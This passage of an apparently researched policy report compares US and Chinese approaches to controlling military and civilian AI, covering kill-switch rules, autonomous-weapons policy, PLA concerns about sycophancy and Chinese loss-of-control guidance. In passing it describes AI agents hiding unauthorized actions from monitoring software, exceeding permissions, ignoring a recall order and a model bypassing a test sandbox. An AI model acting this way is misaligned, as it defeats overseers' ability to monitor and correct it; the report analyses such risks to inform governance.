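Trump also tells agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company or adversary can, without the government's knowledge and approval, disable, degrade or substantially change an AI system the armed forces depend on. Nguyen summarizes the rule as "no 'kill switches'". Under this rule, if a model starts to misbehave, its developer may no longer be able to shut it down or repair it without the government's approval.

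The military has good reasons for the rule. A company that can disable American systems could do so because its managers disagree with a war or a foreign government puts pressure on them, and a hacker who broke into the company could do it in the middle of a battle. Even well-intentioned updates are dangerous if they are unannounced, because they can change a model's behavior after the army has tested it. Requiring government approval for each change gives the government a chance to repeat the tests. The rule also settles who is in charge, whereas two parties with separate stop buttons can easily give conflicting orders in an emergency.

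On the other hand, the developer often knows the model best. It sees how the same model behaves for thousands of other customers, and may find a serious fault long before the military does. Suppose a developer discovers that its agents have learned to hide unauthorized actions from the software that monitors them. It can correct the civilian version within hours, but before correcting the military version it has to find an official with the authority to approve the change, explain the fault and wait. If that official wants the change tested first, the military may run the faulty version for days.

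The rule may take less control away from developers than it appears to. The government had already conceded in court that Anthropic could not manipulate its government model after delivery. A developer has no way to shut off a model running on classified computers it can't reach. The rule would matter more for systems that run on a company's own servers, where the company can see the traffic and cut it off.

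The rule's effect on control therefore depends on whether the government can do the developer's part of the job. NSPM-11 requires controllable systems, which Nguyen takes to mean that officials must be able to monitor a system while it runs and shut it off as soon as something goes wrong. If they have people on duty who can do that, the military loses little by excluding the developer and gains protection against outside interference. Otherwise, it has removed a possible safeguard before the replacement is ready. The evidence currently points more towards the second outcome, since three in ten project officials can't say whether anyone will be monitoring the system.

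Agencies could avoid much of the problem without giving companies a veto over operations. Trump forbids only changes that the government has not approved, so an agency could approve some in advance. For example, a contract could require the developer to report serious faults within an hour and let a named duty officer decide whether to follow the developer's advice to suspend the model immediately. This arrangement would reduce readiness only slightly. It would also show whether officials mainly object to companies making military decisions or to anyone interrupting a system in use.

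### The rules for autonomous weapons

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, was issued in 2012, and its best-known revision came in January 2023. It regulates such weapons without banning them. AGORA's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, an entry in a database of AI policies, summarizes its requirements that weapons be tested and that people be able to intervene if a weapon begins to act in unintended ways. Gallego's letter, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), adds that procedures under the directive ensure that weapons work as intended, operate within a limited area, can be shut down and resist manipulation by an enemy. NSPM-11 requires similar properties of all military AI, but the directive required them of weapons more than three years earlier.

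In NSPM-11, Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to issue an updated version and ordered a review every year after that. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. Vincent's December report does not mention a new version, but this is weak evidence because the report is about plans for the Autonomous Warfare Command. Without a published revision, there is no basis for saying what changed or whether the rules became stricter.

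The delay, if there is one, could be good or bad for safety. Gallego thought that 90 days was too short to study how changes would affect the risk to American troops, and asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire. A late revision might mean that officials took those concerns seriously, or that they are still arguing about which requirements to drop. Horowitz thinks an update is sensible, because the technology has changed and officials were expecting one, but says that everything depends on its contents.

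The directive's reach will depend on what it counts as a weapon. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research center CSIS, argues that software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right, even if a separate drone or missile does the damage. This could bring Agent Network, Hegseth's project for running battles with AI agents, under the directive's testing rules. With a narrower definition, the Pentagon could test a drone thoroughly but test the software that directs it much less. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, also favors updating the definitions. He warns that people still do not agree on what an autonomous weapon is, which was awkward for the Anthropic dispute because one of the two contested limits concerned autonomous weapons.

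Congress could make the outcome more durable. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that a Senate panel had approved its own rules by July. Nguyen wants lawmakers to write the revised directive into law and fund independent evaluation of AI systems. But National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that the Senate's defense bill would also give a new command for robotic and autonomous systems its own authority over operational testing. The officers responsible for fielding these weapons would also help judge whether the weapons are ready.

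## The Chinese military between faster decisions and Party control

China has no independent legislature that could write testing rules for its autonomous weapons, as Congress can for American ones. The People's Liberation Army (PLA) answers to the Chinese Communist Party, a principle that RUSI's *Cheka with Chinese Characteristics* traces to Mao Zedong, who declared in 1938 that "the Party commands the gun" and must never let the gun command the Party.

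This principle gives the Party a special reason to fear AI that acts on its own. The Party keeps officers obedient by controlling promotions and punishing disloyalty, and neither method works on a software agent. If an agent moved troops or opened fire without orders, the Party would have lost control of its forces even though no officer had rebelled. China's leaders also see AI as a possible threat to the Party's own security (War on the Rocks, 2026).

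On the other hand, a leader who distrusts his generals might well prefer an obedient AI to a popular commander with allies in the officer corps and political ambitions of his own. Maintaining Party control is a reason to want AI that stays within its orders, but it may also be a reason to give AI more of the army's work.

### What the PLA wants from AI

The PLA calls its goal "intelligentized" warfare. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024) describes intelligentization as the third of three overlapping phases of modernization. Mechanization gives the army modern machinery, informatization connects its forces through digital networks, and intelligentization adds AI. In 2017, Xi Jinping told the army to speed up intelligentization. Many Chinese strategists see AI as a chance to overtake the United States. PLA Daily's *把握军事智能化发展时与势* (2026), an October article on seizing the moment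 for intelligentization, opens with Friedrich Engels's remark that new technology changes how armies fight, often against their commanders' will. The remark reads like a warning to officers who would rather wait to adopt AI.

Faster decisions are a large part of AI's appeal to the Chinese military. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University claimed in 2025 that their system, built on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a task they said would take human planners 48 hours. Reuters could not verify the claim, according to the Taipei Times (2025), and speed alone does not show that the assessments were good.

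*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) reports that the PLA also sees decision aids, which analyze information and suggest actions, as a way to make up for perceived weaknesses in its officer corps. This could be dangerous because an officer who needs the software's help to plan a battle may not be able to tell when its plan is wrong.

### What Chinese officers and scholars worry about

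Bresnick read 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022 and focused on the 59 that discussed obstacles to adopting it. Authors affiliated with the PLA wrote 20 of the 59, people in the defense industry wrote 16, and academics at civilian universities wrote 12. Most of the writers believed the United States was ahead.

Many of these authors distrusted the technology. They complained that nobody could explain how AI systems reach their recommendations, and they feared that unreliable systems might hit civilians or friendly forces. Some warned that losing control of a system could escalate a conflict. Bresnick lists 20 examples of such concerns. Eight are about explaining AI's decisions and only two are about controlling it, one of them being that people may never be able to control AI completely. The list is a selection, so it does not measure how often the authors raised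 each concern.

They were also unhappy with the PLA's testing. Some wrote that nobody can test an autonomous weapon in every situation it might face, and others wrote that tests are expensive and standards are missing. Some military data is still on paper, and because China has not fought a war in more than four decades, it has to train its AI largely on exercises and simulations that may not resemble combat.

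These articles are good evidence that Chinese experts can discuss AI's faults in print, but weaker evidence that the army acts on the discussion. Bresnick does not claim that the authors influence policy, and he warns that they may censor themselves or lack access to secret programs. Researchers who call test facilities inadequate may also be hoping for money to build new ones. Despite their doubts, the authors generally favored developing military AI because they saw it as China's best chance of winning a future war.

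The articles also predate today's AI agents, and most of the concerns are about reliability rather than alignment.

More recent Chinese writing comes closer to discussing alignment. Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, cite experts from a PLA artillery academy who found that DeepSeek's V3 model sometimes gave unstable or risky tactical advice, such as assigning targets too aggressively. Evaluators at defense institutes complained that the test samples were too small for firm conclusions. Other analysts feared that relying on the model's opaque reasoning could weaken human oversight of lethal operations.

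Supporters of wider adoption proposed three layers of security: distributed verification, digital watermarks to trace the model, and stricter login checks. These measures would mainly protect a model from theft and tampering. They would do little to stop an untampered model from assigning targets too aggressively when an authorized user operates it.

In June 2026 a writer in PLA Daily, the newspaper of the Party's Central Military Commission, which runs the armed forces, described sycophancy, a fault that clearly comes from training. A sycophantic model tends to tell users what they want to hear, even when the facts contradict it. Liu (2026), in *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield*, reports that the writer blamed training methods and human feedback, and called the fault a "severe threat" to an army that relies more and more on automated systems.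 Such a model could confirm a commander's chosen plan and leave out the alternatives.

According to AGC Communication News' *CINA. Allarmi sulla IA Sicofante in teatro di combattimento*, the writer proposed that military models undergo "anti-sycophancy" training before deployment, along with tests of whether they stick to the facts under pressure. Systems that advise commanders would have to present their assumptions, the evidence against their conclusions and alternative scenarios. Several models would check each other's answers, with people overseeing the process.

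This is a sensible program, but it imposes an alignment tax. Training and testing would delay deployment, and a commander who has to read the counter-evidence loses some of the speed that made the system attractive. Checking one model with another takes fewer resources but is less dependable. If developers trained both on the same kind of human feedback, both may flatter the commander. The article contains proposals rather than rules, and it does not show that the PLA has funded any of them.

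### Who gives the orders

PLA Daily has consistently held that AI may sort information and suggest options, but a human commander makes the final decision and bears responsibility for it. *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (Lim, 2026) reports a search of more than 145,000 of the newspaper's articles, which found this claim in 45 articles from 2018 and 153 from 2025. The newspaper's AI coverage also grew, from 967 articles to 2,513, so the share making the claim rose only from about 5% to 6%. Most of the increase therefore comes from the newspaper writing more about AI. Still, PLA Daily has not dropped the principle as enthusiasm for AI has grown.

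The newspaper seldom defends human command as a way of keeping the Party in charge. By Lim's count, arguments about operations and responsibility outnumber arguments about Party control by more than 20 to one. He cautions that language about professional responsibility can still serve political ends. The newspaper prints only what the military leadership authorizes, so its articles show the official position but not what officers privately believe.

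China's leaders endorse the same principle. The PLA's news site republished a Xinhua article by 魏, 周 and colleagues (2026), *强化风险意识 确保安全可控*, that quotes Xi's demand to keep AI always under human control. In March 2026 Jiang Bin, a defense ministry spokesman, said that weapon systems must stay under human control and that letting algorithms decide who lives or dies risks "technological runaway". TRT World's *China warns US military use of AI could breach ethical limits* shows that he was criticizing the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted access to American AI. China gave up nothing by making these remarks, and they embarrassed a rival, so they are weak evidence of how the PLA treats its own systems.

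Human control can also become a formality. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told the American state broadcaster VOA that commanders under wartime pressure may come to rely on machine recommendations unless clear rules specify which decisions people must make. An officer who approves every recommendation within seconds satisfies PLA Daily's principle but provides little protection against bad ones.

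### What the army buys

Procurement records are better evidence than speeches because they show what the PLA was willing to pay for. Probasco and colleagues examined more than 9,000 unclassified AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. The PLA wanted software that could predict social unrest, find targets at sea and in space, and combine intelligence from many sources. One request was for a system to control more than 80 airborne assets at once over distances of more than 200 miles.

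Most of the requests had fairly small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were for experiments and prototypes. None was for a major weapons system. A short deadline can be reasonable, since a team can build a rough prototype in four months and spend the next year testing it. The danger is that commanders may like the prototype and start using it before anyone has tested it. The requests do not show how often this happens.

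The army also buys tools based on civilian language models. Cheung and Lau found dozens of procurement documents over six months in which it explicitly asked for tools built on DeepSeek's models. These are a tiny share of the roughly 25,000 notices posted on the procurement platform each day. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* also describes requests for models from Alibaba, iFlytek and other Chinese developers.

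DeepSeek's main models are open-weight, so the PLA can run and retrain them on its own computers without the developer's permission. It therefore faces no dispute like the Pentagon's with Anthropic. But the PLA and its contractors are then responsible for aligning the models for military use, and retraining can weaken whatever restraint the developer built in.

PLA authors also value DeepSeek as proof that China can do without foreign AI, which could make officials reluctant to admit the model's faults. The artillery academy's criticism shows that experts can at least publish technical complaints. They would find it harder to argue that the army should wait for a better model, because they would then be criticizing the policy as well as the product.

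Drones create another pressure for autonomy. BusinessWorld, which carried the same Reuters investigation as the Taipei Times, reports that about two dozen tenders and patents involved drones that could recognize and track targets and fly in formation with little human intervention. If an enemy jams the radio link, a drone can turn back or carry on alone. If it always turns back, jamming is enough to stop it. Some of the writers in Bresnick's study therefore wanted more autonomy, while others preferred to improve communications. Better communications would preserve human control but might fail in the kind of war the PLA is preparing for.

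This evidence does not show which systems the PLA has in service. Deployments are a state secret, and Reuters could not establish whether suppliers had built all the products, according to TechCentral. Patents may describe systems that are never built. Bresnick notes that the PLA had also published no official guidance by 2024 on its concepts for intelligentized warfare. Outsiders can read the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons and argue about whether it is strict enough, but they have much less information for judging China's approach.

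### Does distrust make the army careful?

Xi's distrust of his officers is unusually visible. On 24 January 2026 the defense ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, its chief of joint operations. Lim calls them the last two men at the top with substantial operational experience. Of the six members Xi appointed in 2022, only Zhang Shengmin remains, and he made his career in discipline inspection. The Institute for National Strategic Studies, part of the US National Defense University, suggests the purges may have ended a tacit bargain that gave the army considerable autonomy.

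A leader in Xi's position has good reason to insist on AI that obeys the central leadership. He would not want a regional commander to have a system that could start a fight over Taiwan, whether on the commander's orders or because the software misbehaved. He might also pay for safeguards that make a system reject a disloyal general's orders. American presidents valued coded locks on nuclear weapons for a similar reason. If so, one-man rule could be good for at least part of alignment.

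Central control has a practical limit, however. If one officer controlled 80 aircraft and took 15 seconds to approve each one's next move, a single round of approvals would take 20 minutes. The officer would have to delegate decisions to subordinates or the software, or lose the speed the system was meant to provide. Bresnick suggests in *China Bets Big on Military AI* that centralized decision-making may make it harder for the PLA to use AI decision aids at all.

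Control also depends on people who can recognize a bad recommendation from the software. Lim argues that Xi is removing experienced commanders while investing in systems meant to make up for their absence. The remaining officers may be more loyal but less able to challenge the software, and those promoted for loyalty may hesitate to override a system the leadership favors.

The same distrust could encourage carelessness in the lower ranks. An officer who has seen superiors disappear has a strong incentive to report that everything works. At the end of 2025 the Central Military Commission issued disciplinary regulations against "false war-preparedness" and "fabricated training results", so the leadership evidently knows that units lie to it. An officer willing to fake exercise results might also fake the results of an AI trial. For example, if a drone ignored a recall order in one test out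 of 50, the project leader might blame the radio rather than report the fault and miss the deadline.

Lim's main concern is false data. Suppose an operation needs 600 working vehicles, and units report 700 but have only 500. A decision aid could calculate correctly and still recommend an attack that is bound to fail. Alignment would not fix this, because the system already has the right goal but is working from false information. The problem is limited to systems that depend on human reports, so one that tracks submarines from sensor readings is much less exposed.

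PLA Daily discusses both halves of the problem but does not connect them. Lim found about 340 articles on AI and data quality, and mentions of data fabrication rose from six in all of 2025 to 24 in the first half of 2026. None of the articles suggests that frightened officers might corrupt the data that military AI depends on. The writers may not have noticed the connection, or they may know that they cannot print it because it would mean blaming Xi's purges. Lim says he can't tell which is true from open sources. Officers could also be working on the problem in secret, which would weaken his conclusion that the army can't fix a problem its newspaper is unable to identify.

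Fear of punishment can also make people careful. Officers would be in serious trouble if their AI system attacked the wrong ship, so they have reason to test it thoroughly first. This incentive is weaker for failures that superiors might never discover, such as an AI agent exceeding its permissions in a supply system but still delivering the fuel on time.

Xi has strong reasons to control who can order an attack, and his subordinates have strong reasons to hide bad test results. Distrust could therefore easily leave the PLA with strict rules of command but poorly tested software. This is an inference from how the institution works. There is no well-documented public case of the PLA fielding an AI system that it knew to be badly aligned, or of holding one back for that reason.

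### Evidence from a rival

Much of the English-language evidence on the PLA comes from American institutions that exist to advise the US government. The Emerging Technology Observatory uses procurement requests to argue for tighter limits on chip exports. Probasco and colleagues are careful about what their data can show, but the requests are no longer online and their study does not cite individual documents, so their reading is hard to check. We should therefore treat claims about Chinese carelessness much like Jiang's claims about American carelessness, as accusations by a rival that may also be true.

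The strongest evidence comes from Chinese authors' admissions against their own side's interest, such as the artillery academy's findings about V3 and the Central Military Commission's warning about fabricated training. These admissions suggest that the PLA has much the same trouble with trust and testing as the Pentagon, but they do not show that it cares less about losing control.

Comparisons like this can speed up the race. Probasco and colleagues conclude that China's rapid prototyping should push American leaders to reform procurement and experiment faster, though they also call for responsible adoption and for talks with China about decision aids.

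## What the Chinese government has said and required

China's civilian regulators publish far more about AI than its army does, but much of it is weak evidence that the government takes alignment seriously. A government that intended to neglect alignment could still give speeches in favor of it. A five-year plan is slightly better evidence, because it shapes officials' budgets and priorities. Binding rules are stronger evidence, because they take time and money from companies that the state wants to grow. The best evidence would be cases in which officials held back a useful system, or spent public money, to make AI safer.

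### Speeches and plans

In April 2025 Xi Jinping led a study session on AI for the Politburo, the two dozen officials at the top of the Party. Xinhua, the state news agency, summarized his speech in six paragraphs in *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). One paragraph is about risk, and in it Xi asked for faster work on laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Most of the rest is about catching up in chips, software, data and talent.

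Three later documents also combine ambition with caution. An international conference in Shanghai issued the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025) in July 2025. The national plan for 2026–2030, available in English as EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, followed in March 2026. Xi Jinping spoke at the next Shanghai conference in July 2026 (*Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, 2026).

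| Document | On speed and ambition | On risk and control |
|---|---|---|
| Politburo session, April 2025 (Xinhua) | "seize this critical moment and win superiority in the field of AI" | "ensure the safety, reliability, and controllability of AI" |
| Action Plan, July 2025 (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs) | "fully unleash the potential of AI" | "unprecedented risks and challenges" |
| Five-year plan, March 2026 (EUCLERA) | "seize strategic advantages in AI industrial applications" | "advance a full-lifecycle AI risk management system" |
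| Shanghai speech, July 2026 (Xi) | "seize this rare, historic opportunity" | "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" |

"Controllable" has several meanings in Chinese policy. In April 2025 Xi also called for "autonomously controllable" chips and software, meaning technology that doesn't depend on foreigners. The word can also refer to political control or cybersecurity, according to Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a collection of expert comments.

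"Loss of control" is less ambiguous. Arcesati says the Shanghai speech was the first time Xi is known to have used the phrase about AI specifically, although he had used it in January about future technologies generally. She still doubts that China's leaders are worried about alignment as AI safety researchers understand it. An essay published the day before the speech in the Party's main theory journal suggested a broader concern with preserving human judgment and power.

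The five-year plan contains far more on AI safety than its predecessor, which mentioned it only briefly. The only specific risks the plan names are data abuse, deepfakes and privacy breaches, according to *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), from the Beijing organization Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China. Yet the planners also want to explore "pathways towards general AI", a goal that had not appeared in a major national policy document since 2023. The Chinese term is vaguer than the English "AGI", and "explore" is a cautious verb. Even so, the plan does not mention the danger of losing control of general AI.

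There is also little sign of funding for safety. The plan's passage on risk management has neither a budget nor a deadline, while the head of the state planning agency projected that AI-related industries would produce more than 10 trillion yuan a year by 2030.

Beijing's economic priorities, however, may weaken the incentive to rush. One contributor to DigiChina's *Xi's Message to the Politburo on AI* argues that after ChatGPT appeared, the government chose to spread AI through the economy instead of concentrating resources on a few companies trying to build AGI. A state that mainly wants AI in factories and hospitals loses less by waiting three months for a safer model than a state that expects whoever builds AGI first to gain a decisive advantage.

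### Guidance on losing control

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main internet and AI regulator, has described loss of control in much more detail than Xi has. In September 2024, two bodies under the CAC published an AI Safety Governance Framework, a catalog of risks and countermeasures. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), the drafters could not rule out that a future AI would obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with people for control. In Framework 2.0, a year later, they added that the AI might first become suddenly more intelligent, and they made "preventing loss of control" part of a governing principle.

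According to *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025), the drafters' countermeasures call for people to keep the final say at critical stages of an AI system and for developers to consider "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. The drafters also want developers to keep sensitive data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons out of training.

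A circuit breaker provides controllability more than alignment. Like the stop order in the army logistics example, it works only if it reaches every part of the system and no agent looks for a way around it. Training agents not to look for a way around it is alignment work, which is harder to specify in a list of countermeasures.

The framework is not binding, but Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States would. Four months after the framework's first version, the committee that writes many of China's technical AI standards drafted a list of the standards needed to carry it out. Ten days after the second version, the committee invited organizations to help write a standard for grading risks by a system's intelligence, purpose and scale of use. The standards that Sheehan and Singer reported as finished by October 2025 covered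 labels for AI-generated content, which are useful against deepfakes but don't test whether an agent stops when told to.

The CAC and other agencies came closer to addressing that problem in May 2026, when they issued guidelines for AI agents. Developers are to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behavior, and users should have the final say over an agent's decisions. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a security risk. Their effect depends largely on how much improvement officials expect, since a developer with very poor monitoring could improve it and still miss most unauthorized actions.

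Official testing may give more weight to familiar faults. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reported in July that the authorities had started building a benchmark to address concerns such as data leaks and hallucinations (false statements that models make up). A model could do well on tests for both and still exceed its permissions.

### What companies must do by law

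China has regulated AI largely one application at a time. The law firm Latham & Watkins lists rules on recommendation algorithms from 2022, on synthetic media from January 2023 and on generative AI from August 2023. Under the generative AI rules, a company that offers the public a chatbot capable of influencing opinion must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. The chatbot's answers must uphold "core socialist values" and must not encourage people to overthrow the state.

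To register a service, a company has to train the model to avoid forbidden subjects, test it and prepare the paperwork, all before it can earn anything from the service. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes an industry "already grappling with strict content controls" and a licensing regime.

The Cybersecurity Law requires less of AI developers. Legislators added an article on AI in 2025, which took effect in January 2026. It commits the state to supporting AI research, training data and computing infrastructure, and to strengthening ethics rules, risk monitoring and safety supervision. The article does not set a test that developers must pass, so by itself it places very little burden on them.

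The newest binding rules cover AI services, such as AI companions, that imitate a human personality and maintain an emotional relationship with the user. Jiang (2026), in *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction*, reports that the CAC and four other departments issued them in April, to take effect on 15 July. A provider must assess the service's safety and report to the provincial regulator before launch, and again when the service reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users.

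These rules are partly political. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *China proposes new rules to govern human-like AI* (2026) reports that the draft prohibited content that endangers national security or involves illegal religious activities, along with obscenity, gambling and violence. *China's new AI rules*, from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), also describes concern about emotional dependence and manipulation, especially among minors and older adults. This concern overlaps with alignment because an AI companion rewarded for keeping people talking may learn to discourage them from seeing their friends, even though nobody at the company wanted that.

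The rules on generative AI and on human-like services apply only when a company offers a service to the public in China. A developer that tests agents on its own computers, as OpenAI was doing in July 2026, does not have to register them, and neither does the PLA. Yet an agent can break out during internal testing, before the developer has finished its safety work or released the model.

### Political obedience is not alignment

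Content control limits what a model tells its users, but not how it behaves when it carries out a task. For example, a chatbot that never discusses the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989 could still use a password without permission, while a well-aligned chatbot would discuss the killings freely if its developer wanted it to.

Training for political compliance and training for alignment share some methods. Developers can do both by rewarding approved behavior, and can check the results by giving the model difficult requests. Chinese companies that have spent years on political compliance therefore have staff and tools they could use for alignment. Officials also have a procedure for examining models before public release, and they could add tests for unauthorized actions. This would take much less effort than creating a regulator from nothing, though the examiners would need new skills, because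 a list of forbidden questions can't show what an agent does during a day-long task.

Beijing does not put speed above everything else in AI development. It required companies to comply with political controls even though this slowed launches and made chatbots less useful, during years when Chinese developers were well behind American ones. Sheehan and Singer find that the main motive for China's binding AI rules has been control of politically sensitive content, with privacy, discrimination and jobs as secondary concerns. This suggests that the state is most willing to accept such drawbacks when a rule protects its hold on power.

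Self-interest could still lead the Party to fund alignment, because an AI that escaped human control would also escape the Party's control. But an individual official has much more reason to worry about a chatbot giving a forbidden answer than about losing control of an AI. Suppose the official spends three years in a post. Without content controls, a popular chatbot will almost certainly insult Xi in that time, and users will share the screenshots. If a serious loss of control has a 1% chance of happening each year (an invented figure), the official has a 97% chance of leaving the post before it happens. Superiors can also check content controls by typing in a question, whereas they would need experts to check an AI agent's behavior.

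The Party also expects AI to help it rule. Xi held a Politburo session on governing the internet in November 2025. The Georgetown University researchers who translated Xinhua's official summary, *At the 23rd Collective Study Session* (2025), think Xi sees AI as more of a help than a threat to the Party's control online. If so, the Party has political reasons both to adopt AI quickly and to be careful with it.

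The rules on AI companions are the best evidence that the Chinese government will make sacrifices to prevent AI harms that don't endanger the Party, such as a lonely pensioner's attachment to a chatbot. The Party may, however, see any widespread social harm as a threat to stability. If so, it probably also sees AI agents that disrupt Chinese banks or hospitals as a threat. It is less likely to see harm to foreigners that way, such as an agent breaking into an American company during a test in Hangzhou.

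### New controls in late 2026

On 16 October 2026 two ministries proposed restricting exports of 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI. A Commerce Ministry spokesperson said the measures would help "ensure that AI remains under human control". Colville explains in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* that the draft would ban exports of AI systems that are good at writing and running malicious code, escaping sandboxes (isolated test environments) or copying themselves.

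Companies would need a license to export a frontier model that has at least 2 trillion parameters, took at least 10²⁶ calculations to train, or places in the top ten of a major ranking. Companies had to start registering exports of the listed technologies immediately.

The proposed ban covers several of the abilities that make a loss of control possible. The danger is also practical for China, since a model from the Chinese company Moonshot bypassed a British test sandbox in August. But export controls are an odd way to prevent a loss of control, because the developer could keep running the same model inside China, where it could escape just as easily. The ban makes more sense as a way to keep cyberweapons away from foreigners.

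ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) describes the controls on frontier models mainly as a way to protect intellectual property. It also says the draft has the side effect of giving companies an incentive to release large models before the rules become final, because technology that is already public is exempt. That could leave less time for testing.

It is also uncertain how much the system will burden developers. The largest Chinese training runs had used only about a fifth of the computing threshold, though four models exceeded 2 trillion parameters. The ministries also plan to grant automatic licenses for exports involving open-source AI. Colville mainly questions whether the system will amount to much more than extra paperwork.

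The Chinese government has shown that it will intervene when it thinks valuable technology is leaving the country. In December 2025 Meta signed a deal to buy Manus, a Chinese AI agent company that had moved to Singapore, and Chinese authorities later forced the companies to reverse the deal. There is no well-documented case of Chinese officials stopping a model's release because they feared it would escape control.

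They may soon have more power to do so. In March AI Safety in China saw no sign that a comprehensive AI law was imminent and expected legislators to keep adding provisions to existing laws. On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, an official at the state planning agency, said the agency was speeding up legislation to cover AI from development to use. Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn về quản lý* reports him saying that developers and operators must disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. If that duty applied to internal testing, it would fill the biggest gap in the current rules. Wang also promised transition periods and trial schemes that leave companies room to make mistakes. SBS's *중, '통제 불능' 우려 확산에 AI 규제 강화* cites Bloomberg's interpretation that Beijing is trying to strike a balance while recognizing that AI could escape control or assist cyberattacks.

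Meanwhile, regulators have continued to address more familiar harms. In December the industry ministry proposed a mandatory ethics standard for humanoid robots, as Global Times' *China's MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* (2026) reports. The standard would let users turn off a robot's emotional mode with one touch.

### Does Beijing mean it?

Sheehan and Singer make the strongest case that Beijing is serious. They concluded that Framework 2.0 was meant mainly for a Chinese audience rather than for diplomacy. The CAC released it during a domestic cybersecurity week, not at the United Nations General Assembly a week later, and experts from companies such as Alibaba and Huawei helped write it. The first version had also led to standards.

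Xi's statements to domestic audiences support them. The five-year plan, which Chinese officials have to carry out, repeats almost word for word what he told the Politburo about early warning and emergency response. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, another contributor to DigiChina's collection, expects his Shanghai speech to lead to more testing before release and stricter limits on what companies may publish.

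Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group writes that when Chinese models lagged, decision-makers treated the safety of general-purpose models as a distant concern. Now that these models are close to the frontier, she argues, China wants to lead on AI governance and needs to show that it shares other countries' worries. She leaves open whether the change is "strategic or opportunistic".

The setting of Xi's speech fits this explanation. He was celebrating a new international AI organization based in Shanghai and offering developing countries 5,000 training places. Right after calling for human control, he criticized countries that define national security too broadly, a criticism probably aimed at American technology restrictions. Lu adds that China still places only modest requirements on general-purpose models.

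The timing of the Chinese government's statements about loss of control doesn't show whether they are sincere. A government that cared only about its image would start talking about the risk once its companies caught up, but so would a sincere one, because more capable models are more dangerous.

Chinese leaders could also believe what they say and still spend little. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) describes policymakers who largely see AI as powerful but governable. If they think ordinary regulation can manage the risk, they will see no need for expensive precautions, much like the leaders in the two-state example who underestimate the danger and rush. This explanation fits the evidence better than pure diplomacy does, because it accounts for both the detailed guidance written for a Chinese audience and the lack of costly alignment requirements.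 Sheehan and Singer, who take the guidance seriously, also find that China gives more weight to development than to risk "in both rhetoric and practice".

Wang's disclosure duty could provide better evidence. If Alibaba had to report that an agent exceeded its permissions in an internal test, and regulators then delayed the model until the company fixed the fault, Beijing would be holding back one of its leading developers for the sake of alignment.

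## What Chinese AI developers have promised and done

Chinese law leaves most decisions about alignment to companies until they offer their AI to the public. Several developers have promised to test their models for dangerous behavior, and at least one has delayed a release on safety grounds. Their actions also matter for the state, because the army builds tools on some of their models and officials can pressure companies without passing a law.

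### Who has promised what

At an international AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, their main commitments are to assess risks at every stage of a model's life, set thresholds for unacceptable risk, explain how they will stay below them, and keep investing in tests. A company must not develop or deploy a model if it can't reduce the risks enough. Each company also agreed to publish a safety framework, according to Electronic Specifier's *Tech companies agree safety commitments on development of AI*.

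Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, was the only Chinese company among the 16. The commitments' drafters had approached other Chinese companies before the summit, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) doubts that these companies stayed away for lack of interest. A second Chinese developer, 01.AI, joined in February 2025 (MLex, 2025).

In December 2024, China's AI Industry Alliance, led by a research institute under the industry ministry, issued its own safety commitments. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* counts 17 signatories, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, and finds that the text closely mirrors the Seoul commitments. According to AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024), signatories commit to set up safety teams, test models rigorously, protect data and infrastructure, be more transparent and support safety research. AGORA's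 summary doesn't mention a duty to withhold a model that the company can't make safe, which is potentially the most expensive promise in the Seoul text.

In July 2025, DeepSeek and other signatories published accounts of how they had carried out the alliance's commitments. The companies were reporting on themselves, so the accounts are much better evidence of which commitments they wanted to be seen fulfilling than of how well they fulfilled them.

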